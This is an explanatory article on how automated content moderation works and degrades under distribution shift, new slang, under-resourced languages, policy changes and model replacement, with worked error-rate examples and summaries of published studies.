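# When automated content moderation degrades and people must step in

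## How automated moderation works and where people come in

Content moderation is deciding which posts and accounts on an online platform break its rules, and acting against them. On the web forums of the 2000s, people read every post, but large social networks have too many posts for that. In the spring of 2023, Facebook had 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month for each reviewer, according to company figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Large networks therefore leave most of the sorting to automated moderation, which is software that decides, or helps decide, whether content or an account breaks a platform's rules. AI chat services use similar filters to check users' messages and the models' responses.

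Engineers build automated moderation software from past decisions about posts. When the language, the news, the rules or the staffing change, the software makes more mistakes, and people have to take back some of the work. How well they manage depends a good deal on what work they were already doing.

### From upload to appeal

People are involved before anyone posts anything, because a policy team writes the rules. These rules have many exceptions. *Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (Halevy, Canton-Ferrer and colleagues, 2020), a survey written at Facebook, lists some of the company's exceptions. A user could explain how to make explosives if the context was clearly fireworks or fishing, and could use a word associated with hate speech if the intent was not hateful.

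Somebody then has to turn the rules into labelled examples, because engineers need one set to train a model and another to test it. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes this process at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Policy makers label the first few hundred examples themselves, to settle what counts as a correct answer. They spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who then produce a few hundred labels a week, often with several rounds of correction. Going from a few hundred good labels to a few thousand usually takes several months. People still have to label some examples for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of showing it finished ones, but it needs fewer. In Meta's tests, a few hundred examples often worked as well with this method as tens of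 thousands did with the other.

Suppose a football supporter uploads a photograph of a man in a rival team's shirt, with the caption "We know where you drink. See you Saturday."

The software first compares the upload with a matching bank, a stored list of known forbidden items. Matching works well on exact copies but is harder with near copies. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) gives an example with three images. The first shows a false health headline, the second is a screenshot of it with a computer's menu bar along the top, and the third looks almost the same but has two words changed, which makes the headline true. A loose match removes all three, including the true one, while a strict match misses the screenshot. A mistaken entry in the bank is worse than a single bad decision because the software repeats the mistake for every copy.

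The supporter's photograph is new and matches nothing, so it goes to a classifier, a model that scores how likely each post is to break a rule. A conventional classifier learns only from labelled examples, while a language-model moderator is a large language model that works from the written policy. Liu and colleagues' prompt contains an instruction, the policy and the post, along with the account's name, biography, stated country, follower count and recent posts. The model reasons through the policy step by step and returns a verdict with a probability.

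Some platforms can't afford to run a large model on everything. *Filter-And-Refine* (2025) describes a video service with hundreds of millions of uploads a day, where a cheap model filters out low-risk videos and a large multimodal model, which handles images and sound as well as text, checks the rest. If the cheap model filters out a video by mistake, the large model never checks it.

At Meta, one system scores a post and another determines whether to delete it, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a reviewer. The usual scheme has two thresholds. For example, a platform might remove posts that score 0.95 or more, send those from 0.60 up to 0.95 to a reviewer, and leave the rest up. The football caption scores 0.70. If about 70% of posts with that score break the rules, removing them all would be wrong about 30% of the time, and leaving them all up would be wrong about 70% of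 the time. A reviewer's time is therefore more useful here than on a post that scores 0.99. The platform may demote the post while it awaits review.

Lykouris and Weng criticize fixed thresholds for several reasons. The number of borderline posts and the number of reviewers on shift both vary, so the same band can give reviewers too much work one day and too little the next. When conditions change, the most important problem is that only reviewed posts get a human label. If a new kind of abuse scores 0.20, nobody reviews it, so no label shows that the score was wrong, and the next model inherits the error.

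To get around this, platforms let users report any post, whatever its score. Platforms may also recheck posts that have become popular. For example, Halevy and colleagues describe a post with 15 comments expressing disbelief after being shown 1,000 times as a likely hoax. Reviewers can also check a sample of what the software has already removed.

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), a paper on Facebook's review system, describes how cases reach reviewers. Each case, or "job", has a language, a region and a suspected violation, and goes into a queue with similar jobs. Reviewers can take only the jobs that match their skills. They may clear the post, act against it or pass it to someone else, which takes from a few seconds to many minutes. Meta orders its queues by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule. Its reviewers once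 spent most of their time on users' reports, many of them trivial, but software now closes some of those reports automatically.

Reviewers escalate hard cases, passing them to someone with more authority or expertise. Meta's *How review teams work* describes cases going from reviewers with the right language and subject knowledge to specialists on the operations and policy teams. At the time of Halevy and colleagues' survey, disputed facts went to certified fact-checkers outside the company.

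A reviewer opens the football post, sees a stranger's face and what looks like a threat, and removes the post. The supporter appeals, explaining that the man is his brother-in-law, and the post is restored after a second review. The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that are reversed. It captures wrongful removals better than wrongful approvals, because people whose posts wrongly stay up have no reason to appeal.

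Who does the second review is changing. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026 as the company began moving to more advanced AI systems, people remain in charge of writing policy, training and testing models, monitoring their performance and making the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. The document does not include the same commitment for appeals over individual posts. Language models can also help human reviewers. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*, a 2026 survey, describes models that pick out the relevant policy clause for a reviewer.

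Reviewers' decisions become training data for the next model. Makhijani and colleagues list how to divide reviewers' time between enforcing current rules and labeling training data as one of the system's ongoing problems.

### Counting the mistakes

Take a platform that receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 2,000 break the rules. Its system catches 1,800 of them and wrongly removes 200 others.

| | Breaks a rule | Breaks no rule | Total |
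|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 1,800 | 200 (wrongful removals) | 2,000 |
| Left up | 200 (missed violations) | 997,800 | 998,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is the share of removed items that did break the rules, here 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. Recall is the share of rule-breaking items that the system catches, here also 1,800 out of 2,000. The two figures match only because the system happened to remove as many posts as there were violations. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that were right, is 99.96%, but software that removed nothing would still score 99.8%.

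Prevalence is how common rule-breaking content is. It is 0.2% among the uploaded posts and about 0.02% among the posts left up. Platforms usually publish the second kind of figure. Counting views instead of posts can change the result considerably. If each of the 200 missed violations drew ten times as many views as an ordinary post, they would make up 0.2% of views. Facebook's published figure for hate speech in the third quarter of 2020, quoted by Makhijani and colleagues, was 0.10% to 0.11% of views.

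People have to label content to produce any of these numbers. A sample of the removals is enough to estimate precision, but estimating the total of 2,000 violations, including the 200 that the software missed, requires a sample of all content.

A model is calibrated when its scores match true frequencies, so that about 80% of posts scored 0.8 break the rule. The two-threshold scheme depends heavily on calibration. If a model gives a score of 0.97 to posts that break the rule only 75% of the time, the system removes posts that it should have sent to a reviewer.

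This kind of overconfidence is common. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested six general-purpose language models on about 200 items from each of seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful, and all six were overconfident. Dividing each model's raw scores by one fitted constant cut the calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any verdict. Liu and colleagues found a related problem at Meta. A reasoning model has usually written out its conclusion before it states its probability, so the scores cluster near 0 and 1, leaving few cases in between to send to a person. Averaging the scores from several separate runs of reasoning spreads them out again.

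Hu's results also show that a single accuracy figure is a poor summary of a model's errors. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items and missed 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged only 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Both are small models, about two years old, and a large platform can do far better now. But when violations are rare, even a low error rate produces many wrong flags. A newer commercial model in the same test, gpt-4.1-mini, flagged 5.7% of harmless items. At that rate, the platform in the table would wrongly flag about 57,000 posts to find fewer than 2,000 violations. Everyday posts are mostly much easier than benchmark items, so the real number would be lower, but it would have to be nearly 300 times lower to match the 200 in the table.

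### What changes when conditions change

Precision and recall describe a system on a particular stream of posts. Write x for a post's content and y for the correct decision about it. The stream then has a joint distribution p(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting each combination of content and correct decision. Distribution shift is any difference between the p(x, y) on which engineers built the system and the one it now meets. The joint distribution splits in two ways:

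p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a paper on educational software, classifies data shifts by which of four probability distributions changes. In moderation, p(x) is the mix of content, p(y) is the share of posts that break the rules, p(y|x) is the chance that a given post breaks them, and p(x|y) is what violating and harmless posts each look like.

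In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y|x), stays the same. Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, studied reader comments at a German newspaper across the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when words such as "coronavirus" and "quarantine" suddenly became common. An insult to another reader was still an insult, but a classifier's training data from 2019 contained few comments about quarantine, whether insulting or polite.

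In label shift, the share of posts that break the rules, p(y), changes, while the content of violating and harmless posts, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a tense month ends and people post half as many threats and insults, worded just as before. The million posts now include 1,000 violations. The system still catches 90% of them (900) and still wrongly removes about 200 harmless posts, so precision drops from 90% to 82% even though the software hasn't changed. The scores also become miscalibrated. A score of 0.8 used to mean odds of four to one that a post broke the rules. With violations half as common, the odds are two to one, so only about 67% of posts with that score break the rules.

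Concept drift is a change in p(y|x), meaning that the right decision for the same content changes. Justen and colleagues give the examples of new hate-speech regulations and a manager's decision to raise the bar for blocking comments. If the football platform's policy team decided that menacing captions count as threats even between relatives, the supporter's post would go from allowed to forbidden with its text unchanged. The notation in *Case as Judge* (2026) gives every correct label a date to account for such changes, and it allows new rules to add categories as well as redraw old ones. More training on the old labels doesn't help, because it only reinforces the old rule.

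The kinds overlap. The label shift in the example also changed p(y|x) for ambiguous posts, which is why the 0.8 scores went wrong, even though no rule or word had changed its meaning. *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2026) states that the categories are not exclusive. It adds that software can detect a change in p(x) by itself, whereas a change in p(y|x) typically shows only in freshly labelled data.

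Papers use the terms for drift inconsistently. Cerqueira and colleagues and Justen and colleagues both use "concept drift" for any change in the joint distribution, and call a change in p(x) "virtual" drift and a change in p(y|x) "real" drift. Justen and colleagues also count a change in the share of abusive comments as virtual drift. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) uses "distributional shift" only for real drift. For moderation, the narrow sense of "concept drift", which covers real drift alone, is more useful because it identifies the cases where someone must decide again what the right answer is.

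Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *DriftGuard* that the mix of posts can change measurably with no loss of performance, and that a small rise in abuse aimed at one group can matter a great deal even when the overall mix hardly changes.

Not every failure comes from this kind of unintentional shift. Users who misspell a slur to get past a filter also change p(x), but unlike people who pick up a new word from the news, they are responding to the filter and will respond again when it is repaired. Software faults can also cause failures while posts and rules stay the same. For example, an engineer may install a new model but keep the old model's thresholds. Fixing this requires undoing the change rather than collecting new labels.

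When reviewers are lost, the classifier's precision and recall can stay unchanged while the posts it sends for review sit unread. Makhijani and colleagues separately simulate a surge in posts and a shortage of reviewers with a particular skill, and their queues have little spare capacity for either. In one simulated reassignment of work, a review centre went from 96.4% to 99.6% busy, and the average time to a decision rose from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

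## How new language and new topics lower accuracy

A classifier learns which words were associated with rule-breaking in its training data. The simplest kind gives each word a weight and scores a post by adding up the weights of its words. For example, "idiot" raises the score and "recipe" lowers it. A word that never occurred in the training data has no weight, so it adds nothing to the score, and a word that has since become an insult keeps the weight it had when it was harmless.

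Lists of forbidden words have a similar weakness, because words that gain a hateful sense often keep their ordinary one. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) give "snowflake" and "ratchet" as examples in *HALTT*. Both are now insults, but people still use them to mean a flake of snow and a tool. A filter that blocks or allows every use of "snowflake" will therefore either remove posts about winter or miss the insult. The team started with 21,263 entries from nine lists of abusive terms and narrowed them to 19 words with both kinds of sense.

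Larger models use the surrounding words to interpret a word, which helps them tell the two senses apart. But they learn a word's meanings from training text, and if that text is older than the insult, they may treat the word as literal.

New targets and subjects also lower accuracy. If most insults in the training data targeted refugees, the model may put some weight on the word "refugees" itself, so the same insults score lower when people aim them at virologists. A polite post about refugees may score too high for the same reason.

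New topics and new language can raise the error rates on the platform with 1,000,000 posts. Suppose an earthquake fills it with harmless news footage that resembles forbidden violence, and the wrongful-removal rate rises fivefold, from 0.02% to 0.1% of harmless posts. Or suppose 1,000 violations in new slang replace harmless posts, and the software catches 30% of those violations.

| | Before | News footage | New slang |
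|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 2,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Caught | 1,800 | 1,800 | 2,100 |
| Missed | 200 | 200 | 900 |
| Wrongful removals | 200 | 1,000 | 200 |
| Precision | 90% | 64% | 91% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% | 70% |

The footage lowers precision but does not change recall. The slang lowers recall but raises precision slightly, because the software makes 300 more correct removals and no additional wrong ones. Anyone who checked only a sample of removals would think the system had improved.

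### Why a random split hides the problem

Engineers usually test a classifier by shuffling their labelled posts, training on most of them and testing on the rest. The test posts then come from the same weeks as the training posts, so a word that became popular halfway through that period appears in both sets. In real use, a model classifies only posts written after its training data ended. Engineers can imitate this with a time-ordered split, training on earlier posts and testing on later ones.

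Justen and colleagues compared the two methods on their German newspaper data, which contains 256,173 comments from November 2018 to June 2020. Professional community managers checked every comment before publication and rejected 16,850 of them, or 6.6%. The data includes these rejected comments, which could not have been collected from the public website.

The researchers described each comment by its use of the 3,000 most frequent words and two-word phrases, and had an automatic tool choose and combine classifiers. They trained one model on comments from the first year and another on the same number of comments from the whole period, 32.7% of them from the last eight months. They then tested both models on the same set of comments from those eight months, excluding any used in training.

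The researchers scored the models with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the monthly results, F1 is often lower than both, which is impossible for a single class, so the figures must be averages of the scores for abusive and acceptable comments.

| Test month | F1, trained on the first year | F1, trained on the whole period |
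|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 |

Over all eight months, the classifier scored 0.632 with the random split and 0.590 without it, so the random split overstated how well the classifier would have worked in use. The gap averaged about 0.04 up to February and about 0.10 from March, when the pandemic dominated the news. In March and April, "corona" appeared 3,019 times in the comments. Other new words included "Maskenpflicht" (the duty to wear a mask) and the surname of Christian Drosten, a prominent virologist.

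Because both models judged the same comments, the wider gap is good evidence that old training data hurt performance. But the gap accounts for only part of the decline. The model trained on the first year lost 0.182 between November and June, and the second model lost 0.121, about two-thirds as much. The later comments may have been harder to judge, or the share of abusive ones may have changed. Most of the second model's training data was also old.

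In a second experiment, the researchers divided the comments into five consecutive four-month blocks and cut each to 5,007 comments. They trained a classifier on each block and tested it on all the others. F1 fell by as much as 0.31 when the test block came after the training block, but little or not at all when it came before. The researchers suggest that news coverage builds on older stories, so later comments contain much of the earlier vocabulary.

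These classifiers were weak even at the start and relied on word counts, so the size of their losses is a poor guide to how much a modern language model would lose. The random split, however, has the same flaw for any model.

### When the mix of posts changes as well

An earlier, often-cited Italian study found larger losses. In *Time of Your Hate*, Florio, Basile and colleagues (2020) trained two models on about 11,000 tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them on monthly samples of about 2,000 tweets from September 2018 to February 2019. The tweets were about immigrants, Muslims and Roma. The F1 score on hateful tweets fell by 0.227, from 0.557 to 0.330, for AlBERTo, a neural language model pre-trained on Italian tweets. It fell by 0.284 for a support vector machine, an older type of classifier.

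However, the share of hateful tweets in the samples also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, which lowers precision by itself, as in the earlier example of label shift. In September, AlBERTo caught 53.5% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 17% of the others (calculated from the published figures). With February's mix, the same rates would give an F1 of 0.32, close to the 0.33 that the researchers measured. The same calculation for the support vector machine gives 0.25, against a measured 0.26. The change in the mix is therefore enough to explain both losses.

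By February, AlBERTo had become more likely to flag any tweet, hateful or not. It caught 71% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged about 24% of the others. Florio and colleagues think the lower share of hateful tweets probably affected the results for the last two months. They also suspect that the people labelling the tweets had become less consistent, because their guidelines used examples from earlier years. If so, some of the labels used to score AlBERTo were also out of date.

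*Hatevolution*, a newer study by Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025), found the same problem in language models. It tested 20 models on 3,000 English-language Reddit posts from a Singapore dataset, scoring each year from 2017 to 2022 separately. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had the best average. Its F1 on hateful posts fell every year, from 0.76 to 0.60, while its F1 on the other posts stayed at about 0.74. The researchers argue that models rely too much on older associations. Their example is "gammon", a word for a kind of ham that became a British political insult.

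But one of the 20 models, FLAN-T5-small, never flagged any post as hateful, so its scores depend only on the share of posts that were hateful. Those scores imply that this share fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022. Given those shares, GPT-4o's scores imply that it caught about 81% of hateful posts in both years and wrongly flagged about 31% of the other posts in 2017 and about 36% in 2022. If neither rate had changed, its F1 score on hateful posts would still have fallen to about 0.635, so the smaller share of hateful posts explains roughly four-fifths of the decline. The rest could be a real loss of accuracy, or chance, since the 3,000 posts were spread over six years.

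Di Bonaventura and colleagues also checked whether the models that did best on ordinary, undated benchmarks did best on the researchers' own two tests, one using the yearly posts and the other using sentences with new words. They compared the models' rankings on four benchmarks with their rankings on each test. Seven of the eight correlations were negative, from -0.07 to -0.31, and the eighth was 0.19. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks are an unreliable guide to performance over time.

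However, all eight of the 90% confidence intervals include zero. The interval for the correlation between HateCheck, one of the benchmarks, and the yearly posts runs from -0.59 to 0.13. With only 20 models, the results can't distinguish between no relationship and a modest one in either direction. The benchmarks agreed better with each other, with an average correlation of 0.36, but a single correlation of that size from 20 models would have an interval of about -0.02 to 0.65. These correlations add little to the case for dated tests, though the random-split problem is real and makes it reasonable to want them.

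### New words and newer models

The second test in *Hatevolution* avoids the problem of the changing mix. It uses 341 pairs of Reddit sentences that are identical except that one has a new word from 2020 to 2023, such as "doomscrolling", and the other has an older expression with the same meaning. The verdict should be the same for both sentences. Six of the 20 models changed their verdict in more than 10% of pairs, and GPT-4o did so in 9.4%. Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity, changed its verdict in 2.9%.

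A low rate of changed labels isn't always a good sign, since a model that classifies everything as harmless never changes its label. A model may also change its label when one ordinary synonym replaces another, so not all of the changes happen because the words are new.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *New Terms, New Toxicity*, tested more recent models on Chinese slang that looks harmless. For instance, "country girl" is a hostile label for feminists, and "Android" can mean a person of low status. The team collected 974 such terms. Their test included 490 sentences that used slang abusively or for other forbidden purposes, and 134 that used harmless slang. GPT-4o caught 56% of the forbidden uses, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 86%, and a November 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 3 Flash 92%.

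On 368 sentences without new slang, GPT-4o was right 93% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 92%. The large difference appeared only with the slang, which suggests that more recent knowledge helped, rather than greater skill at moderation in general. Recent knowledge can't be the only reason, because Qwen2.5-72B, another model from 2024, caught 78%. It may have had more Chinese text in its training data. Qwen3-Max's score may be too high, because the researchers used that model to help select the terms and write example sentences.

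Almost all of GPT-4o's errors on the slang were missed violations, as in the new-slang column of the table above. It interpreted the words literally and rarely flagged harmless slang.

Commercial moderation services did much worse. Perspective detected 6% of the forbidden uses, a Tencent service 17%, and the better of two Alibaba services 26%. Baidu's service detected none, but it also detected none of the ordinary hate speech in the other test, so its failure had little to do with new words. Language models have greatly reduced the problem, then, but a platform that still runs an older classifier to save money may have most of it.

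### Languages and dialects with little training data

For many languages, the training data was a poor match from the start. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022 for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026). The tweets included samples in eight languages, and on average 0.29% were hateful. The researchers tested the best of several classifiers for each language, as well as GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, which they gave no examples.

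No system had both high precision and high recall in any of the languages. GPT-5.1 caught a large share of the hate, but with very low precision. Results were worst for the non-European languages. The amount of training data wasn't the only influence, since the systems did worse on English, which has more resources than any other language, than on several other European languages.

Weak detection also means more work for reviewers. In a simulation where reviewers checked the highest-ranked tweets first, about 1,000 reviewers could prevent much of the exposure to hateful tweets in German. A similar result in Arabic required at least ten times as many reviewers, partly because there were more tweets and partly because the classifier ranked them less accurately. With the staffing the company had reported, Tonneau and colleagues describe Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese as "effectively unmoderated"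 in the simulation.

A single language label such as "Arabic" can also cover very different dialects. *Detecting Hope, Hate, and Emotion in Arabic Textual Speech and Multi-modal Memes* (2025) counts six major regional dialect groups and argues that a classifier needs training data from all of them. A model with high average accuracy can still perform badly on one dialect.

Many people also mix languages in one sentence, or write one language in another's script. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), a review of language gaps, says that single-language datasets don't cover such posts and that most safety tests leave them out. It also describes AfriHate, a collection of hate-speech datasets in 15 African languages, where performance depended heavily on the language. The AfriHate paper notes cases in the Global South where platforms failed to moderate at all, and others where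 they removed harmless posts because of a keyword taken out of context. Poor coverage of a language can therefore cause both missed violations and wrongful removals.

Local training data can help even a small model. *LionGuard 2* (2025) describes a moderation system for Singapore, where people mix English with other local languages. The paper reports that the system's first version, a lightweight classifier built for this kind of text, could outperform systems based on large language models. But someone had to collect and label the local examples first, and if a language has few labelled posts when a model is built, there are probably also few people ready to label new slang when it appears.

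### What retraining restores and what it costs

The usual remedy is to retrain the model on newer labelled posts. In one experiment, Florio and colleagues did this every month, adding about 2,000 tweets each time. For the February test, they had trained AlBERTo on 9,991 recent tweets, slightly fewer than the 11,009 old ones used for the original version. Its F1, averaged over hateful and other tweets, was 0.679, compared with 0.587 for the original. Both versions were tested on the same tweets, so this comparison is fairer than comparing results from different months.

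The retrained model wrongly flagged about 9% of the harmless tweets, down from 24%, but it also caught only 54% of the hateful ones, down from 71%. Some of the improvement in F1 therefore came from adjusting to a month with less hate by flagging fewer tweets. Raising the old model's threshold might have achieved part of that gain without retraining, although engineers would still have needed some newly labeled tweets to choose the new threshold.

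More training data did not always improve the results. When the researchers trained AlBERTo on the latest month alone, it scored 0.673 in February, nearly as high as with all five months. Adding the old tweets to that single month lowered the score to 0.636. They estimate that AlBERTo's training data should be no more than about six months older than the posts it classifies. The support vector machine, which needed more examples, scored higher with the old tweets in some months.

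*Sustainable Machine Learning Retraining* (2025) separates the choice of which data to retrain on from the choice of when to retrain. Engineers can keep the full history or use a sliding window, which drops old examples. They can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait until monitoring software detects a change. According to *When to Retrain* (2026), companies commonly choose a fixed schedule, partly because there is little evidence about when a cleverer method works better.

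Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026), in *From Competition to Collaboration*, give an example of how scheduled retraining can help. They trained a classifier to predict which questions on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums, would attract many views. They measured it by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen popular question scores higher than a randomly chosen unpopular one. Unlike F1, ROC-AUC doesn't change just because popular questions become rarer. Without retraining, the score fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in 52 weeks, slightly worse than guessing. With retraining every 13 weeks, it mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, rising to about 0.80 in the weeks of retraining and then falling again.

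Popularity probably changes faster than the language of abuse, so a moderation classifier may not need retraining as often. But the pattern of recovery and decline suggests that one round of retraining won't be enough. Engineers also need time to collect labels, train the new model and install it, and as *When to Retrain* points out, the old model keeps making decisions in the meantime.

Labels are often the hardest part to get quickly. In the new-slang example, 700 of the 997,700 posts that stay up are in the new slang, or about one in 1,425. Meta's researchers often needed only a few hundred labelled examples for reinforcement learning. Reviewers sampling at random would have to read about 428,000 posts to find 300 in the new slang, which would take nearly 3,600 hours at 30 seconds each. The 300 slang posts that the software caught are much easier to find, but it already handles those correctly.

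Platforms can shorten the search by using users' reports, or by searching for a new word once someone notices it. Justen and colleagues suggest active learning, in which people label the posts most likely to improve the model, typically those near its decision boundary. This helps with borderline cases, but it won't find slang that the model scores at 0.20, well below that boundary.

A model can also look words up. Cui and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to search the web when it met a term that might be new slang. The share of forbidden uses it caught rose from 62% to 93%, slightly more than Gemini 3 Flash caught without web search. Most of the gain came from the training, since a version with similar training but no search caught 88%. Search helped most with terms the original model hadn't known, raising the share caught from 85% to 94%.

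Looking up a word avoids retraining the model for each new term, but it works only after people have explained the term online. The test included only terms whose harmful meaning already appeared in search results, so it left out the newest slang. Platforms still need someone who knows what those words mean.

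## How new rules and replaced models change decisions

Retraining on new posts and looking up new words both rely on the platform's rules staying the same. When a platform rewrites a rule, it causes concept drift itself, but it at least knows the date of the change. A platform's decisions can also change without a new rule, when engineers replace the model or its supplier updates it.

In the earlier example, the football platform starts to treat menacing captions as threats even between relatives. A trained classifier can't take the new rule as input, and its training data still contains joking threats between relatives labelled "allowed". Somebody must find and relabel those posts, which *Policy-as-Prompt*, a Spotify paper (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025), points out is often impractical. A language-model moderator has the policy in its prompt, so the policy team can change a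 paragraph and the next decision will use the new version.

Palla and colleagues see a drawback in giving a model its rules in a prompt instead of training it on labelled examples. A few badly labelled examples make little difference in a training set of thousands, but a prompt may state the rule only once, so an ambiguity there can affect every decision. The platform has to compare the model's decisions with human ones to find out whether the model interprets the rule as intended. It therefore still needs labels for testing, though not for training.

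### Whether models follow a rule they have just received

*GMP* (Dong, She and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 language models on 2,000 English texts under four invented sets of rules, one each for news livestream comments, esports chat, shopping reviews and a coding forum. Anything a rule set didn't forbid was allowed, so an ordinary insult broke the shopping rules but not the esports rules. Safety training teaches models to treat insults as harmful, so the esports rules contradicted what the models had learned.

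| F1 with no examples in the prompt | News | Esports | Shopping | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.42 | 0.54 |

At least for DeepSeek-V3.1, most errors were wrongful flags. Its average precision was 0.44, so more than half of what it flagged was allowed. Together with its F1, that precision implies a recall of around 0.9, meaning it caught nearly everything the rules forbade. In one example, the rules permitted prejudice about age, and the text mocked a millennial for being unable to deal with people except by phone. DeepSeek-R1 flagged it anyway, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly allowed it.

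GPT-4.1's precision was 0.72 on the shopping rules and 0.51 on the esports rules. Dong and colleagues cite this as evidence that models fall back on their training when the rules contradict it, but precision also falls when violations are rarer. The benchmark's published counts imply that at least 30% of the texts break the shopping rules and at most 25% break the esports rules, and the real gap is probably much wider. If the shares were 50% and 20%, a model with identical error rates under both sets would drop from 0.72 to about 0.39, a larger drop than GPT-4.1's. The comparison therefore doesn't show that GPT-4.1 followed the esports rules less well. A more direct test would use only texts whose correct label differs between two rule sets and count how often the model's label changes with the rules.

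The labels are also imperfect. Three language models, two of which appear in the table, labelled the texts, and people decided only when all three disagreed. Still, with precision as low as 0.44, bad labels are unlikely to explain most of the wrongful flags.

Adding two worked examples to the prompt raised the average F1 of six models by 0.03, and by 0.07 on the coding rules. Longer reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average from 0.60 to 0.65 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 0.57 to 0.55.

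OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b failed to return a usable verdict on about 94% of the texts under three of the four rule sets, so the researchers left it out of the main results. On a real platform, human reviewers would have to judge those posts. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably follow unusual rules better. But a platform can't assume a model is applying a new rule just because the rule is in the prompt.

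### How the prompt's wording and layout matter

Changes that don't affect a rule's meaning can also alter decisions. Hu had models answer with one letter for "flag" and another for "do not flag", and then swapped the letters. On a set of ethics questions, Gemma-2-9B wrongly flagged 26% of harmless items and missed 6% of harmful ones before the swap. Afterward, it wrongly flagged 4% of harmless items and missed 46% of harmful ones.

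Hu also reworded the instructions, which cut Llama-3.1-8B's rate of wrongful flags from 97% to 49% on a test designed to expose overcautious models. Rewording changed Qwen2.5-7B's error rates by no more than four percentage points. These are all small models, and the results may not carry over to larger ones.

Palla and colleagues review experiments by other researchers that found similar effects. A model's performance can fall as the prompt gets longer, well before the prompt reaches the model's limit, and can depend on where in a long prompt the relevant information appears. Changing paragraphs to bullet points, or even altering capital letters and spacing, can also change the results.

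Even a small policy edit is risky because it can affect decisions under other rules. For example, adding a paragraph about threats between relatives makes the prompt longer and moves the rules below it, which could change decisions about nudity or spam. The safest course is to treat every edit as a new version of the moderator, record it, and rerun the tests for all the rules.

### Keeping a library of decided cases

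*Case as Judge*, a November 2026 paper from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu, proposes a system called CaseLaw that stores posts moderators have already ruled on and compares each new post with them, instead of putting the policy in the prompt.

A language model first turns the new post into a structured summary that keeps the phrases most likely to matter. A second model converts the summary into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings. The system then finds the 16 nearest cases in the library. Each case has its own similarity threshold and counts as a vote for its label only if the new post meets that threshold. The system applies the label with the most votes. If the post meets none of the thresholds, it goes to a reviewer.

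When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them. Nobody retrains a model or edits a prompt.

The test used 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which expert moderators had sorted into four risk levels. A revised policy then added exemptions, such as one for posts that only give legal information, and these changed the labels of 10,000 posts. The table averages the results over the four levels.

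| Method | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | 49.8% / 49.8% | 45.9% / 46.1% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2% / 76.6% | 65.1% / 65.6% |
| CaseLaw | 84.6% / 83.9% | 82.9% / 82.8% |

The fine-tuned model, which had been trained further on labelled posts, later scored about as expected for a model still applying the old policy. Such a model would be right on about 77% of the four-fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same, but on few of the others, for a total of about 63%. CaseLaw had new labels, so the comparison shows how much relabelling old cases helps, but not whether a library would beat a model retrained on the same new labels. The library's clearest advantage is speed, because a corrected case affects the next decision.

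The model with the policy in its prompt lost only about four points, less than the fine-tuned model, but it was wrong about half the time under both policies. For distinctions this fine, thousands of decided cases guided the model far better than the written rule did, though the test covered only one mid-sized model.

The method also takes a lot of human work. If the library's 40,000 cases changed in the same proportion as the whole collection, moderators had to relabel about 8,000 of them. At 30 seconds each, that is about 67 hours, plus the time spent on cases the search found that needed no change. The revised policy only moved posts to lower risk levels, whereas a ban on something new would need new cases as well as new labels.

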